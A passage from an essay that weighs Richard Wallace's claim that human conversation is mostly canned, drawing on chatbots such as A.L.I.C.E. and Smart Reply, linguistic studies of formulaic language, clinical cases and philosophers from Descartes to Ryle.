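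Wallace won in 2000, 2001 and 2004. By his account, ten judges in 2001 each spent about fifteen minutes at each of ten terminals, eight run by programs and two by people, and then ranked the terminals from least to most human. BBC News reported that one judge placed A.L.I.C.E. above one of the two people. The other judges did not, and overall the program scored 14 points, while the people scored 19 and 24 and the next best programs scored 10. The silver medal and $25,000 required the judges to rank a program above half the people. Wallace received the bronze and $2,000, which went each year to the best program whether or not it had fooled anyone.

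These results show that a program with enough carefully written stored replies could beat the other entries of the time. They are weaker evidence that A.L.I.C.E. talked like a person, because the judges knew that some of the players were programs and asked questions nobody would ask in casual conversation. Wallace thought this was unfair to his program, and some evidence supports him. The New York Times reported that people who came across A.L.I.C.E. without knowing what it was had always assumed it was human.

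### Wallace's case that people do the same

Wallace came to believe that his program resembled people because people work in much the same way. His "No, who won?" was one of several replies he kept for conversations about sport. If someone asked who he wanted to win the championship, he could say "the team that scores the most points". If they asked about a particular player, he could say he'd heard the man's brother was a boxer.

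Wallace saw the same thing in people who talk for a living. A journalist asks a politician about a particular school, and the politician delivers a memorised statement on education, as if the word "school" had triggered it. A professor hears the same questions every year, most often "Will this be on the test?", and has the answers ready. If a student asks something new, the professor can say "That is not my area of expertise", which works like one of the program's default replies. Wallace also observed that people at parties half listen, nod and say "uh-huh", and often seem to have a reply ready before the other person has finished.

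Wallace gave figures meant to show that a program doesn't need many stored replies. The psychologist Steven Pinker had estimated that a speaker has about ten choices for each word of a sentence, which gives around 10<sup>20</sup> possible sentences of twenty words or fewer. Wallace replied that Pinker's calculations were "way off". In what people typed to A.L.I.C.E., about 2,000 words accounted for 95 per cent of all first words. A given first word was followed by just under two different second words on average, and the average kept falling with each further word.

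Wallace explained this by Zipf's law, a pattern found in language and many other places. When items are ranked by how common they are, the second is about half as common as the first, the third about a third as common as the first, and so on. If remarks follow this pattern, a programmer should write replies to the most common ones first. According to the New York Times, Wallace estimated that about 40,000 replies could answer 95 per cent of what people said.

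### What the numbers can bear

A list of first words can be nearly complete while the list of sentences contains very few of those people say, because many sentences share a first word. "I am cold" and "I have to be at the hospital by three" both begin with "I". Even if speakers had only two choices for every word after the first, Wallace's 2,000 first words would lead to about a billion different twenty-word sentences. His argument works only if the number of choices falls almost to one, and he reported that it does keep falling.

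The average number of different next words recorded after an opening would fall as the openings got longer, whatever people were like. Suppose that only one remark in the record begins "My sister keeps bees and". The record then contains exactly one next word for that opening, although the user could have gone on in hundreds of ways. Almost every long opening in a record of conversation occurs only once, because there are so many possible openings and the record is finite, so the average must approach one. The same count on the sentences in a shelf of novels would show the same fall, and it would not show that novelists have a small stock of sentences.

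The average of two second words for each first word also makes talk look more predictable than it is, because rare first words count as much as common ones. Suppose a record has ten different first words. "I" opens most of the remarks and is followed by eleven different words, while each of the other nine occurs once and so has one word after it. That makes twenty continuations for ten first words, an average of two, but in most remarks the second word is one of eleven. Wallace acknowledged that "I" and "You" had many possible second words, and these are also among the words that people most often begin with.

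Zipf's law alone does not produce Wallace's figure of 95 per cent. If a million different remarks followed the law, the most common 40,000 would make up about 78 per cent of everything said. With ten million remarks, they would make up about 67 per cent. They would reach 95 per cent only if people had about 72,000 different remarks in all. Wallace could answer that his patterns contain wildcards, so each of them catches many remarks. But then the 95 per cent measures how often the program finds something to say, and a reply such as "Can you ask for help in the form of a question?" counts as a success whether or not it helps. By that measure the program could reach 100 per cent, because its last pattern is an asterisk that matches any remark.

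None of this refutes the weaker claim that people often say the same things to a stranger. Wallace noted that in any one run the program usually used only a few thousand of its 41,000 categories, which is good evidence of repetition, but only among people talking to a chatbot. Visitors to the site had all just met A.L.I.C.E., and they kept asking what people ask a new acquaintance, such as its name, where it lived and what it looked like. About half of them were under 18, and Wallace estimated that 10 to 20 per cent were simply abusive. The program also shaped what they said, since its default replies were mostly questions. If it asked thousands of people whether they preferred books or TV, many of their answers would be the same.

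The same goes for Wallace's claim that casual talk is stateless, which he based on "experience with A.L.I.C.E." Stern (2004) quoted the claim with some sympathy in *Unconscious Thinking*, a blog post about the program, but a reader called Rob objected in the comments. He imagined a chatbot remarking that the winter had been very mild. If you answer "No it wasn't", the program has no record of what you are denying. People leave a lot unsaid because they expect others to remember what they are talking about. Rob argued that if casual talk were stateless, conversations with chatbots would seem believable, and they don't.

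Another commenter, Dirk Scheuring, replied that an author could make Wallace's system record much more about the state of a conversation. This defends the software well, but it doesn't support the claim about people, because an author would only need to record the state if it mattered. One of Wallace's own examples also counts against him. To show that people repeat their questions in casual talk, he had someone ask "Where did you go to college?" and get the answer "I told you before, it was Cambridge." Nobody could give that answer without remembering the earlier exchange.

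### Who did the choosing?

A.L.I.C.E. did select its replies, using the order of matching described above. This simple order gave sensible results only because people had already decided, for example, that HOWDY should get the same reply as HELLO and that a request for a sonnet should get a refusal. Wallace called the person who did this the *botmaster*, and more than 500 volunteers contributed to the work. In a process Wallace called *targeting*, the program recorded the remarks it had no close match for, and the botmaster read them, starting with the most common, and wrote suitable replies.

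A user once taught a version of Wallace's program where to find a web page about *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of human beings, by typing in the answer he wanted. Wallace liked the example, but he said in the Slashdot interview that "it all comes down to editing", because the public would also teach the program rubbish that somebody would have to remove.

Targeting looks a little like Skinner's selection by consequences, since replies that fail give way to others. But Skinner's theory doesn't require anyone to understand why a reply failed, whereas the botmaster did understand and could therefore write a better one. So if we say that people converse as A.L.I.C.E. did, we have to say what does the botmaster's work for them. The teenage Wallace did that work himself when he came up with "No, who won?" He had noticed which questions he kept getting and thought of an answer that would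 satisfy people without revealing that he hadn't watched. The reply became automatic afterwards, but inventing it took the kind of thought that his theory leaves out.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disliked both the contest and the theory. He offered a mock award, the "Minsky Loebner Prize Revocation Prize" (Salon, 2003). He told the New York Times that Wallace's idea of conversation was "basically wrong", and compared it to explaining a picture as an object made by putting paint on canvas and then framing it. That description is true of every picture but leaves out what the picture shows. Minsky added that A.L.I.C.E. did not know anything about the world.

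Wallace answered a slightly different criticism, that the program could never have a creative thought. He agreed that it might not be creative, but said that people weren't either, at least in conversation, and that with enough replies A.L.I.C.E. would seem as creative as a person. He also thought that clever people overrate the human brain because they judge it by their own.

He may be right that party talk is rarely creative, but an uncreative reply can still depend on knowledge. "No, it's uphill" is a dull reply that depends on knowing about a road, a bridge and a foot. The program's reply to a question like the driver's would depend on whether a botmaster had foreseen the question, which was Minsky's complaint. Adding replies would help only if whoever wrote them knew about the road.

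### Programs that reuse what people have said

Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, tried to do without the botmaster. His chatbot Jabberwacky stored what its visitors typed and replied to later visitors with lines that people had typed in similar circumstances. His later program Cleverbot worked the same way. Jabberwacky came second to A.L.I.C.E. in 2004, when Carpenter told BBC News that "a hand-coded system cannot keep up" with one that learns. Two years earlier, Wallace had claimed that with fifty botmasters he would reach the goal, whatever it was, before any team building a learning machine did.

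Carpenter won the Loebner Prize in 2005 and 2006. BBC News reported that during the 2005 contest his program, entered as George, accused a judge of not being human. People often say this to chatbots, so the program could easily have picked it up from them. His 2006 entry, Joan, was more coherent than its rivals, but one judge told MIT Technology Review (*How to be human*, 2006) that it was very obviously a program. Another judge, the cyberneticist Kevin Warwick, complained that none of the programs could keep a conversation flowing for long in the 25 minutes allowed.

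Borrowed lines have an advantage over lines written for the program, because each was once a real person's reply to something. But successive lines may come from people with different lives and opinions, so the program can claim to have a sister in one reply and to be an only child in the next, unless something checks the lines against one another.

Google used stored replies for a much narrower job in Smart Reply, a feature of its email service Inbox. It read an incoming message and offered three short answers, any of which the user could send with one tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, reported that it was helping with 10 per cent of all the replies that Inbox users sent from their phones. It managed this by offering suggestions for only about 11 per cent of messages. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, first predicted whether a message was likely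 to get a short reply. The system made no suggestions for the rest, which included messages with open-ended questions or on sensitive topics. Sports talk works for a similar reason, since it comes out only when somebody has asked about sport.

A second network then scored each stored reply by how likely it was as an answer to that message. The engineers had built the store from the sentences that occurred most often in users' email, leaving out any that were rude, misspelt or too familiar, such as "thanks hon!". They grouped the rest by meaning, and people checked the groups. In a day the system offered about 12,900 different suggestions, which fell into 376 groups, and users sent 4,115 of the suggestions. The engineers took this as proof that five or ten canned responses would not have been enough.

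Their figures, which come from people writing to other people, also provide a check on Wallace's. In a sample of 10 million short replies, of perhaps ten words at most, more than 40 per cent occurred only once. Some of these must have differed from others only in wording or punctuation, and the rest of the sample did repeat, so the figures give some support to both sides. The engineers also measured how hard it was to predict the next word of a reply. Given the incoming message and the reply so far, the network was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely words. A better network would be less uncertain, so 17 isn't a measure of people alone, but it is still far more than two.

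Their most useful test of response selection used emails that people had answered with one of the stored replies. Each method ranked the whole store for each email. Ranking the replies by how common they were, without using the email, put the person's actual reply in the top ten 32 per cent of the time. The network, which did use the email, did so 48 per cent of the time. So a program can get surprisingly far without using what the other person said, but it does a good deal better with that information. These were the easy cases, since the test left out every email whose answer was not in the store.

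The network gave high scores to agreement and low scores to refusal, so for many messages all three suggestions would have meant yes. To correct this, the engineers added a rule by hand that usually put a refusal among the three. In their example, the suggestions for "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" are "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* describes a 2017 version with the same rule. All three replies suit the message equally well, and nothing in it settles which of them is true, so the user, who knows whether they are free tomorrow, taps one.

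## How much of what people say is ready-made?

Smart Reply's engineers knew exactly which replies were canned because they had built the list themselves. No such list exists for a human speaker, so linguists can only record people talking and work out which parts the speakers probably had ready. They call these parts *formulaic language*, meaning word sequences that speakers appear to store and use as units, such as greetings, idioms and set phrases. Estimates of how much talk is formulaic range from about a third to more than four fifths, and much of the difference comes from what the linguists counted.

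### Knowing the usual way to say it

Andrew Pawley and Frances Syder (1983) shaped much of this research by pointing out that native speakers use only a small part of what their grammar allows. People say "I want to marry you" but not "Your becoming my spouse is what I want", though both are grammatical. Pawley and Syder concluded that speakers remember a great many clauses and parts of clauses, and estimated that an adult probably knows several hundred thousand sentence-length expressions.

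Foreign learners who don't know a ready-made phrase can use the right words and grammar and still get it wrong. Warren, in *A Model of Idiomaticity*, imagines a Swede who translates word for word and asks "What was it now that you were called?" instead of "What's your name again?" Warren thinks that native speakers memorise phrases partly because they hear them often, and partly because a phrase goes with a particular kind of situation.

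Many of these phrases have slots to fill. Pawley (1985), in *On Speech Formulas and Linguistic Competence*, describes a "speech formula" as a conventional way of expressing a conventional idea. Some formulas are fixed, like "A stitch in time saves nine". Others are frames, such as the one for telling the time, which takes a number of minutes, then "to" or "past", then the hour. Only some words fit its slots, since English speakers say "a quarter to four" but never "a third to four". Someone who says "ten to four" is using a formula throughout, but still has to know the time to fill it in.

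Pawley also points out that "Good morning" is a formula when it is a greeting but not when it describes the weather, so the words alone don't determine whether a remark is formulaic. Speakers also don't always develop a stock answer to a question they hear often. Pawley's paper opens with a question that strangers ask linguists, "And how many languages do you know?", and he admits that he has never worked out a reply that is friendly, honest and informative. Wallace's professor had an answer ready for "Will this be on the test?", but that question is easier to answer.

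### Counting the phrases

Alison Wray, a linguist at Cardiff University, defines a formulaic sequence as one that speakers store and retrieve whole, or seem to, instead of building it with their grammar. She also says that reliably telling such sequences from other strings of words is not simple. Researchers can't tell from a transcript whether a speaker stored a phrase whole, so they have to count something else as a proxy.

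Bengt Altenberg counted repetition. Britt Erman and Beatrice Warren used their own judgement to look for what they called *prefabs*, while Pauline Foster relied on the judgement of other native speakers. Oppenheim compared a speaker's rehearsal of a short talk with the talk itself.

| Count | Material | What counted as ready-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenberg (1998) | About half a million words of spoken British English | Any sequence of words that occurs more than once | Over 80% of words |
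| Oppenheim (2000) | A short speech, practised and then delivered | Sequences that were identical in both versions | 48–80%, average 66% |
| Erman and Warren (2000) | 19 extracts of 100–800 words | Combinations that native speakers prefer to others with the same meaning | 58.6% of speech, 52.3% of writing |
| Foster (2001) | Unplanned talk by native speakers | Phrases that native speakers picked out as ready-made | 32% |

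Altenberg's figure is the highest because his definition is the broadest. It includes pairs such as "of the" and "and I", which occur thousands of times in any large collection of talk because their words are common, even if speakers have not stored them as pairs. His figure would also rise if he added more recordings, since a pair of words that has occurred once may well occur again in the new ones.

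Erman and Warren tested phrases by swapping a word for a synonym and seeing whether the phrase still worked. "I'm afraid I can't come" counts as a prefab because "I'm frightened I can't come" means something else. This is a good test of whether a phrase is conventional, but it doesn't show whether the speaker retrieved it whole from memory. Their sample was also limited to 19 extracts, totalling at most 15,200 words. Another team later used a computer to find sequences in academic writing and reached a figure of 58.75 per cent. This is close to Erman and Warren's figure for speech, but probably by coincidence, since the two counts used different methods and material.

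Oppenheim's speakers had just practised the talk, so they may have composed a phrase in rehearsal and remembered it a little later. People also compose phrases and reuse them within ordinary conversations. *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue* (2022) examined 187 two-person conversations from a recent collection of spoken British English and found 5,893 different multi-word sequences that occurred more than once in the same conversation. Together they occurred 60,494 times, or more than 300 times per conversation. Some of these will have been old phrases. But two people who talk for an hour about a leaking boiler will say "the leaking boiler" many times, even if neither had used the phrase before.

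Newmeyer, in *What conversational English tells us about the nature of grammar*, challenges linguists who hold that natural conversation consists mainly of memorised formulas and simple constructions. He searched a large collection of conversational English and argues that it strengthens the case for a complex grammar. Even on Erman and Warren's figures, more than 40 per cent of the words in speech are not part of any prefab, and speakers still have to compose sentences by joining the prefabs to one another and to those other words.

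### Counting whole replies

If conversation is canned, whole replies must recur, and phrase counts can't show that they do. A direct test is to look for identical sentences. Ring (2025), in *Are most sentences unique?*, did this by computer, ignoring capital letters and punctuation. He was checking Steven Pinker's remark, based on an argument of Chomsky's, that virtually every sentence a person utters is new in the history of the universe.

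The British National Corpus contains about six million sentences of British English from the early 1990s, and 12.5 per cent of them are duplicates. The share was 0.8 per cent in the inaugural speeches of American presidents and 55.8 per cent in recordings of small children with their caregivers. Ring concludes that most sentences outside talk with children are unique, but that it is too strong to say "virtually every" sentence is. His figures give only a rough idea of adult conversation, because the British National Corpus is mostly writing and the only purely conversational collection he used is the one with small children.

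Toddlers repeat themselves a great deal. Lieven, Behrens and colleagues recorded a two-year-old for five hours a week over six weeks, while the mother kept a diary of what the child said. They then checked the 295 multi-word utterances from one further hour against the earlier record. Only 37 per cent were new, and the true share was probably lower, since the child must have said things that neither the recordings nor the diary caught. Wallace would be right about a good deal if adults talked this way too.

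The best evidence on adults comes from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone calls. A computer connected two strangers who had signed up to discuss a topic such as recycling or sport, so the calls are close to the casual talk between strangers that Wallace had in mind. Stolcke, Ries and colleagues used 1,155 of these calls in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*. An earlier project had divided the calls into utterances, each roughly a sentence, and students then labelled each of the 205,000 or so by its function in the conversation.

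Some 19 per cent of the utterances were *backchannels*, the short sounds with which a listener tells the speaker to go on. Of these, 38 per cent were "uh-huh" and 34 per cent were "yeah", so these two backchannels made up about one utterance in seven. Backchannels would be a larger share of turns, because people often produce several utterances in one turn. The calls contain 1.4 million words, about seven per utterance, and most backchannels are a single word, so they make up only about 3 per cent of the words.

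Backchannels such as "yeah" are as close to canned responses as conversation gets, but the listener still has to put them in the right places. Stolcke and colleagues observe that they seem to come at certain grammatical points in the other person's speech. "Yeah" can also answer a question or express agreement with an opinion. The students who labelled the conversations worked from transcripts, and when some of them later listened to the recordings, they changed up to a tenth of their labels for backchannels and agreements. So tone and timing help to determine whether a "yeah" is a backchannel or an agreement.

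If we also count other kinds of utterance that a short stock phrase can often supply, such as agreements, expressions of appreciation and plain yes-or-no answers, the share rises to about three in ten. Greetings, thanks and apologies each make up about one in a thousand utterances or fewer. Nearly half of the utterances are statements and opinions, including one caller's description of a "big, old, fat and sassy tabby".

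*Statistical laws and linguistics differ in naturalistic video and fictional conversations* (2025) found that "yeah" was also common in recordings of video conversations. Of the roughly 300,000 interjections a program picked out, 35 per cent were "yeah" and 4 per cent were "no". People making conversation mostly encourage each other to continue. Screenwriters need characters to disagree, and "no" made up 14 to 17 per cent of interjections in film dialogue.

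*It's not what you said, it's how you said it* (2021) incidentally provides a check on longer replies. It describes an experiment on tone of voice that needed replies with identical wording. The experimenters went through Switchboard's more than 2,400 calls, kept replies that came soon after a remark of reasonable length, grouped them by wording, and discarded any wording that occurred fewer than four times. The longest remaining reply was five words long.

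If the callers had shared a stock of longer replies, some of these should have turned up four times in so many calls. Individual callers may have had their own stock replies, as Wallace had "No, who won?", but the search would miss these unless a caller used exactly the same words in several calls. It would also miss replies that differed only by an "um". But the result fits the emails that Smart Reply's engineers studied, in which even many short replies occurred only once.

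### One telephone call, marked up

Stolcke and colleagues print a short excerpt from a call in which one person asks whether the other is at college and learns that the other is about to finish. The words can be sorted like this.

| Kind | Words from the call |
|---|---|
| Fixed phrases | "Yeah" (three times); "Oh, good for you"; "That's great"; "What did you say?" |
| Frames with an open slot | "do you go to … right now?"; "it's my last …"; "you're a … now"; "I'm working on my …" |
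| Newly composed | The words in the slots ("college", "year", "senior", "projects"); "trying to graduate"; the question "is N C University is that, uh, State" |

The fixed phrases make up six of the fourteen utterances but only 13 of the 58 words, counting hesitations. Adding the fixed words of the frames brings the total to 29 words, or half. Another reader might move "trying to" or "go to college" to a different row and get a different figure. Erman and Warren had the same difficulty with their extracts.

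Even with ready-made frames, the speaker has to work out what fits, as the word "senior" shows. The second caller says "it's my last year", and the first says "so you're a senior now". Nobody had used the word before. The first caller inferred it from knowing that students in the last year of an American college are seniors. "Oh, good for you" is a ready-made phrase, but it fits here because finishing college is good news. It would have been a bad reply to somebody who had just dropped out.

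The newly composed question about the university is also the least fluent part of the speech, with a repeated "is" and an "uh". Pawley thinks that people can plan only a few new words at a time, and that stored clauses let them talk smoothly. The second caller answers "N C State", the first asks "What did you say?", and the second says "N C State" again within seconds. The reply is the same because the question is still open, so a repeated reply need not have been stored before the call.

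### When language or memory fails

Brain damage provides better evidence than any transcript that people store some phrases whole. Aphasia is a loss of language, most often after a stroke on the left side of the brain. Some people with severe aphasia cannot name a cup or put a sentence together, yet can still say "How are you?", count to ten, swear, or sing the words of a song. Since they can't compose sentences, they presumably recall "How are you?" as a whole.

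Diana Van Lancker Sidtis and Whitney Postman (2006) compared the spontaneous speech of people with left-brain damage, people with right-brain damage and healthy people. Compared with healthy speakers, people with left-brain damage used a larger proportion of formulaic expressions, and people with right-brain damage used a smaller one. This suggests that the brain handles set phrases at least partly separately from new sentences. Van Lancker Sidtis calls this a "dual process" model in her chapter of *Formulaic Language*, edited by Corrigan, Moravcsik and colleagues (2009).

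Aphasia also provides a rough test of the claim that talk is canned. Someone who keeps the set phrases but loses the ability to compose sentences can get through greetings and then struggles badly. If people conversed mainly by retrieving whole replies, such a person should still converse well. The test isn't clean, because a stroke that damages composition often damages understanding too. Even so, someone with very few responses can communicate to some extent by choosing well among them. The French surgeon Paul Broca had a patient who could say almost nothing but "tan", yet made himself understood on many subjects by varying his gestures.

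People with transient global amnesia cannot form new memories for some hours, though they remain alert, know who they are and speak normally. They typically ask the same few questions, such as "What am I doing here?", get an answer, and ask again a few minutes later. They often use the same words each time, which can sound like a recording to their family.

A patient with amnesia could keep asking the same questions without having them stored. A woman who finds herself in a hospital bed with no idea how she got there has an obvious thing to ask. When she has forgotten the answer, she is in the same room with the same worry, so she is likely to put the question together the same way again. If she worked out 17 times 6 every five minutes, she would say "102" each time, and nobody would suppose that she had the answer stored. Amnesia shows that the same state and the same cue can bring back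 the same words, but not whether she retrieved or composed them.

It also bears on Wallace's idea that casual talk is stateless. These patients can follow what someone has just said and reply sensibly, so a minute's conversation with one of them may seem ordinary, but a ten-minute conversation does not. They have lost the ability to keep track of the conversation, and the people around them are usually alarmed enough to call a doctor.

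### The photocopier

The best-known experiment on thoughtless replies is reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The researchers suspected that people often go through a social exchange without taking in what the other person says. An experimenter sat in the library of the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, waited until someone had put papers on the photocopier, and then asked to use it first.

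The experimenter put the question to 120 people in one of three ways. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since anyone who wants to use a photocopier has to make copies. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more. The table shows the share who agreed, with the size of each group in brackets.

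| | No reason | "I have to make copies" | "I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (15) | 93% (15) | 94% (16) |
| Big favour | 24% (25) | 24% (25) | 42% (24) |

When the favour was small, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a script, in which a request plus anything that sounds like a reason leads to "yes". When the favour was big, the empty reason had no effect, which they took to mean that people were now paying attention to what the reason said.

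The result is less secure than its fame suggests because the groups were small. In the small-favour condition, 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one, a difference of five people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between those two groups about 8 times in 100. Langer and colleagues instead compared the group without a reason with both groups given one, and that difference was statistically significant. For big favours, the advantage of the real reason was not significant.

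The result has other possible explanations. Someone who hears "because I have to make copies" may assume that the speaker has some need too dull to explain, and letting them copy a few pages first is a small favour. The experimenters also recorded whether people gave way, not what they said, so the study is more about the decision to comply than about ready-made words.

Langer and colleagues tried to extend the finding to letters. They posted a pointless questionnaire to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people from the telephone book, expecting doctors to return it more often when the covering letter had a familiar form. Doctors returned it in 55 per cent of cases when the form was familiar and 32 per cent when it wasn't. The people from the telephone book returned it in 20 per cent of cases when the form was supposedly familiar and 37 per cent when it wasn't. Langer and colleagues suggested afterwards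 that these people were used to a different sort of letter, which is possible, but they had not predicted it.

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), which reports four studies, Valerie Folkes repeated the copier experiment with changes. In the first study, with 82 people, participants were less willing to give way when the reason was something the asker could control. That is hard to explain if any reason at all triggers the script. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) reports 1,514 citations of the original paper, including recent ones that mention it without any doubt. The blogger had to search to find Folkes's paper.

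Even if we take the copier experiment at face value, automatic replies turn up in much the same place as in the recordings. Letting someone copy a few pages is a routine favour, and "Sure, go ahead" is one of the whole replies that most people have ready, along with "uh-huh", "Fine, thanks" and "Good for you". Most people said no when the experimenter had more pages to copy than they did. For the rest of their talk, speakers draw on a large stock of phrases and frames and decide what to put in them.

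## What decides which reply a speaker gives?

A large stock of phrases makes many replies possible, but it doesn't determine which one a speaker gives. Wallace's example "No, who won?" shows this, because more than one kind of person can ask the question this reply answers.

Suppose you spent yesterday evening on your friend Tom's sofa with the football on, reading a magazine and hardly looking up. This morning a stranger at the bus stop asks, "Did you see the game last night?" A good answer is "No, who won?", because it is close enough to the truth and gives the stranger something to talk about.

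Later Tom rings and asks the same question in the same words. He was sitting next to you, so he can't want to know whether the game was on. Perhaps he is teasing you about the magazine, or perhaps the last ten minutes were so good that he wants to go over them again. "No, who won?" might work as a joke. If he takes it seriously, he will worry about you, as families do when a relative has transient global amnesia.

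In the afternoon a detective asks you the same question, because somebody broke into the flat above Tom's during the second half and she wants to know where you were. "No" is as true as it was at the bus stop, but now it would lead her to conclude that you were somewhere else. A better answer is "I was at Tom's, but I wasn't really watching", though you might want to talk to a lawyer before you give it.

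Even if you had had all these replies ready for years, you would still have to choose between them, because the seven words of the question are the same each time. Sorting the replies by kind of asker would not be enough, since a detective may be making small talk while waiting for a bus, and the stranger at the bus stop may be a reporter who has heard about the break-in. You need some idea of why this person is asking and what they already know. *The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions* similarly notes that to reply appropriately to a question, a listener has to determine what the speaker is doing with the words, since a rhetorical question, unlike an ordinary one, does not call for an answer.

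The wording of a reply also depends on what the other person knows. "I was at Tom's" is enough for your sister, who knows Tom, but the detective will need his surname and address.

### Could the whole situation be the trigger?

A behaviourist can answer that the stimulus is the whole situation, not just the words. It includes the detective's badge and what happened on the sofa. Skinner counted the listener among the influences on a remark and held that such influences add up. On this view, you gave three different responses to three different stimuli, and there seems to be no choice left to explain.

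In this form, though, the claim rules nothing out. Some total situation comes before everything anybody says, whether the speaker blurts out a catchphrase or thinks for an hour about how to answer a letter. So the order of events can't show whether the situation triggered the reply or the speaker worked it out.

Whole situations also never happen twice. In Skinner's theory, a remark becomes more likely when *similar* circumstances recur, so the theory depends on what makes circumstances similar. Tom's voice on the telephone is nothing like his face on the sofa, but for your purposes they belong together because both are Tom, who knows where you were. The stranger and the detective might have the same accent and coat, but you have to treat them differently. You are sorting people by what they know and want, which you can't see or hear directly. A behaviourist will say that your past taught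 you to sort them this way, which is surely true, but we were asking what does the sorting now.

Chomsky saw this move as a retreat. He wrote that if the stimulus is whichever property of a situation the speaker happened to respond to, then stimuli are no longer part of the outside world but "are driven back into the organism".

Circumstances can still explain a reply when somebody specifies them beforehand. Skinner described how to get a person to say "pencil" by handing them a sketching pad, offering a handsome reward for a recognisable picture of a cat, and making sure there is nothing in the room to draw with. Chomsky made fun of this recipe, partly because Skinner's most effective method was to say "Please say *pencil*". The recipe would probably work, and anyone could test it. But it works because a person who wants the reward sees that they need a pencil and that the experimenter might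 fetch one. Skinner would say that the lack of a pencil strengthens a mand, his term for speech that a present want makes likely. This correctly predicts the word, but it doesn't explain how somebody who has never had to draw a cat for money recognises what is missing.

### Descartes's talking machine

The French philosopher René Descartes thought a machine could never choose the right reply. In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, he accepted that someone might build a machine that spoke. It might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he could not conceive of it arranging words in different ways to give "an appropriately meaningful answer" to what was said in its presence, which he said even the dullest people can do.

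Descartes argued that a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action, and that nobody could fit in enough parts to cope with everything that happens in a life. He thought people manage because they have reason, which he called a "universal instrument".

The philosopher Michael Wheeler argues in *Plastic Machines* that the machines Descartes had in mind could learn and remember a little, and did not all simply pair each stimulus with a fixed response. But each of their parts suited only one restricted kind of task, and Descartes was betting that no one could fit enough such parts into a machine to match a human being. A.L.I.C.E. was close to the machine he had in mind. Each of its 41,000 categories suited one kind of remark, and none suited the driver's question about the hospital and the bridge.

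Turing considered a later version of the objection, that no machine could behave in as many different ways as a person. He replied that this amounted to saying that machines couldn't store much, which was true in 1950. With more storage, a program can have more replies, but it has to reject each added reply on most occasions, so a longer list makes choosing harder.

### Working out what matters

Descartes had no concept of a computer, a single machine that can follow any set of instructions. A computer doesn't need a separate part for each situation. It could store a great many facts about the world and reason from the relevant ones. Wheeler argues that a talking machine built this way runs into the *frame problem*.

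The name first referred to a technical problem in logic. When researchers described an action to a program, they also had to describe everything the action left unchanged. If the action was painting a door, they had to add that the door was still in the same wall, that the window was still open, and so on. Logicians have more or less solved this by having the program assume that things stay as they are unless something acts on them. The name now usually refers to the broader problem of how a person or program can find the small part of its knowledge that is relevant to what it should do next without first going through all the rest.

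The detective's question shows why this is hard. You know thousands of things about yesterday evening, such as when you arrived, what you ate and the colour of Tom's sofa. Your arrival time is relevant to her question, but the sofa's colour isn't until she mentions that the police found a red thread on the broken window upstairs. The sofa has not changed, so nobody could have marked its colour in advance as worth mentioning or not.

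One could give the program rules of thumb, such as "if a police officer asks about an evening, give times". Wheeler objects that the program will need many such rules, and only a few of them will apply to any one conversation. It therefore needs further rules for finding the right rules, and then rules for finding those. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a story about a robot that sits outside a room with a bomb in it, listing the thousands of facts it has decided to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

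Wheeler quotes a related argument by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. To see two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognised a face. To recognise the face, it must pick out the hair and the outline from the shadows, and to know to look for these features, it needs some wider setting, such as a living room, where there are likely to be people. The same thing happens in conversation. You hear "Did you see the game last night?" as a request for an alibi because you recognise a police interview. You recognise the interview by the badge and the notebook and ignore the detective's shoes, so you must already know which of these details matter here.

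### Does choosing need a chooser?

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) contains a famous argument against the kind of picture all this could suggest, in which something clever in the speaker's head surveys the possible replies and picks one. Ryle was attacking the idea that behaving intelligently means first consulting a rule or a truth in your mind and then acting on it. He pointed out that a person can consult a rule sensibly or stupidly. If doing it sensibly required consulting another rule first, that would require consulting yet another, and nobody could ever begin.

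According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle summed up this regress by saying that knowing how to do something is logically prior to knowing that something is the case. He held that speech can be intelligent without a prior inner act of thinking, though he didn't deny that people sometimes think before they speak.

A behaviourist can use the regress to argue against asking how a speaker selects a response. If every reply needs something to choose it, then presumably every choice does too, and the explanation never ends. This is a good reason not to imagine a little person inside the speaker who does the choosing, since we would then have to explain how the little person talks. But the regress arises only if selecting is itself an intelligent act of the kind we set out to explain, and it need not be. A.L.I.C.E. tried its patterns in a fixed order,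 and Google's Smart Reply scored each stored answer and offered the user some of the best ones. Both programs selected replies without deliberating about how to do so.

Wheeler describes a more striking case, a robot that Anil Seth reported in 1998, which moved around a simple simulated world of power sources and traps. Several independent connections ran from its sensors to its wheels, and each produced a number. The wheels added up these numbers and scaled the result to determine how the robot moved. The robot put its most pressing needs first, did things in a sensible order, and took advantage of opportunities, even though no part of it held a list of possible actions or compared them.

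Seth's robot is rather like Skinner's speaker, in whom many small influences add up until one remark is stronger than the others. But a programmer can read the robot's numbers before it moves, whereas Skinner could usually estimate the strength of a remark only after somebody had made it. So the robot supports Skinner's view that selection can happen without a chooser, and it also shows that his account lacked a description of how the influences combine inside the speaker.

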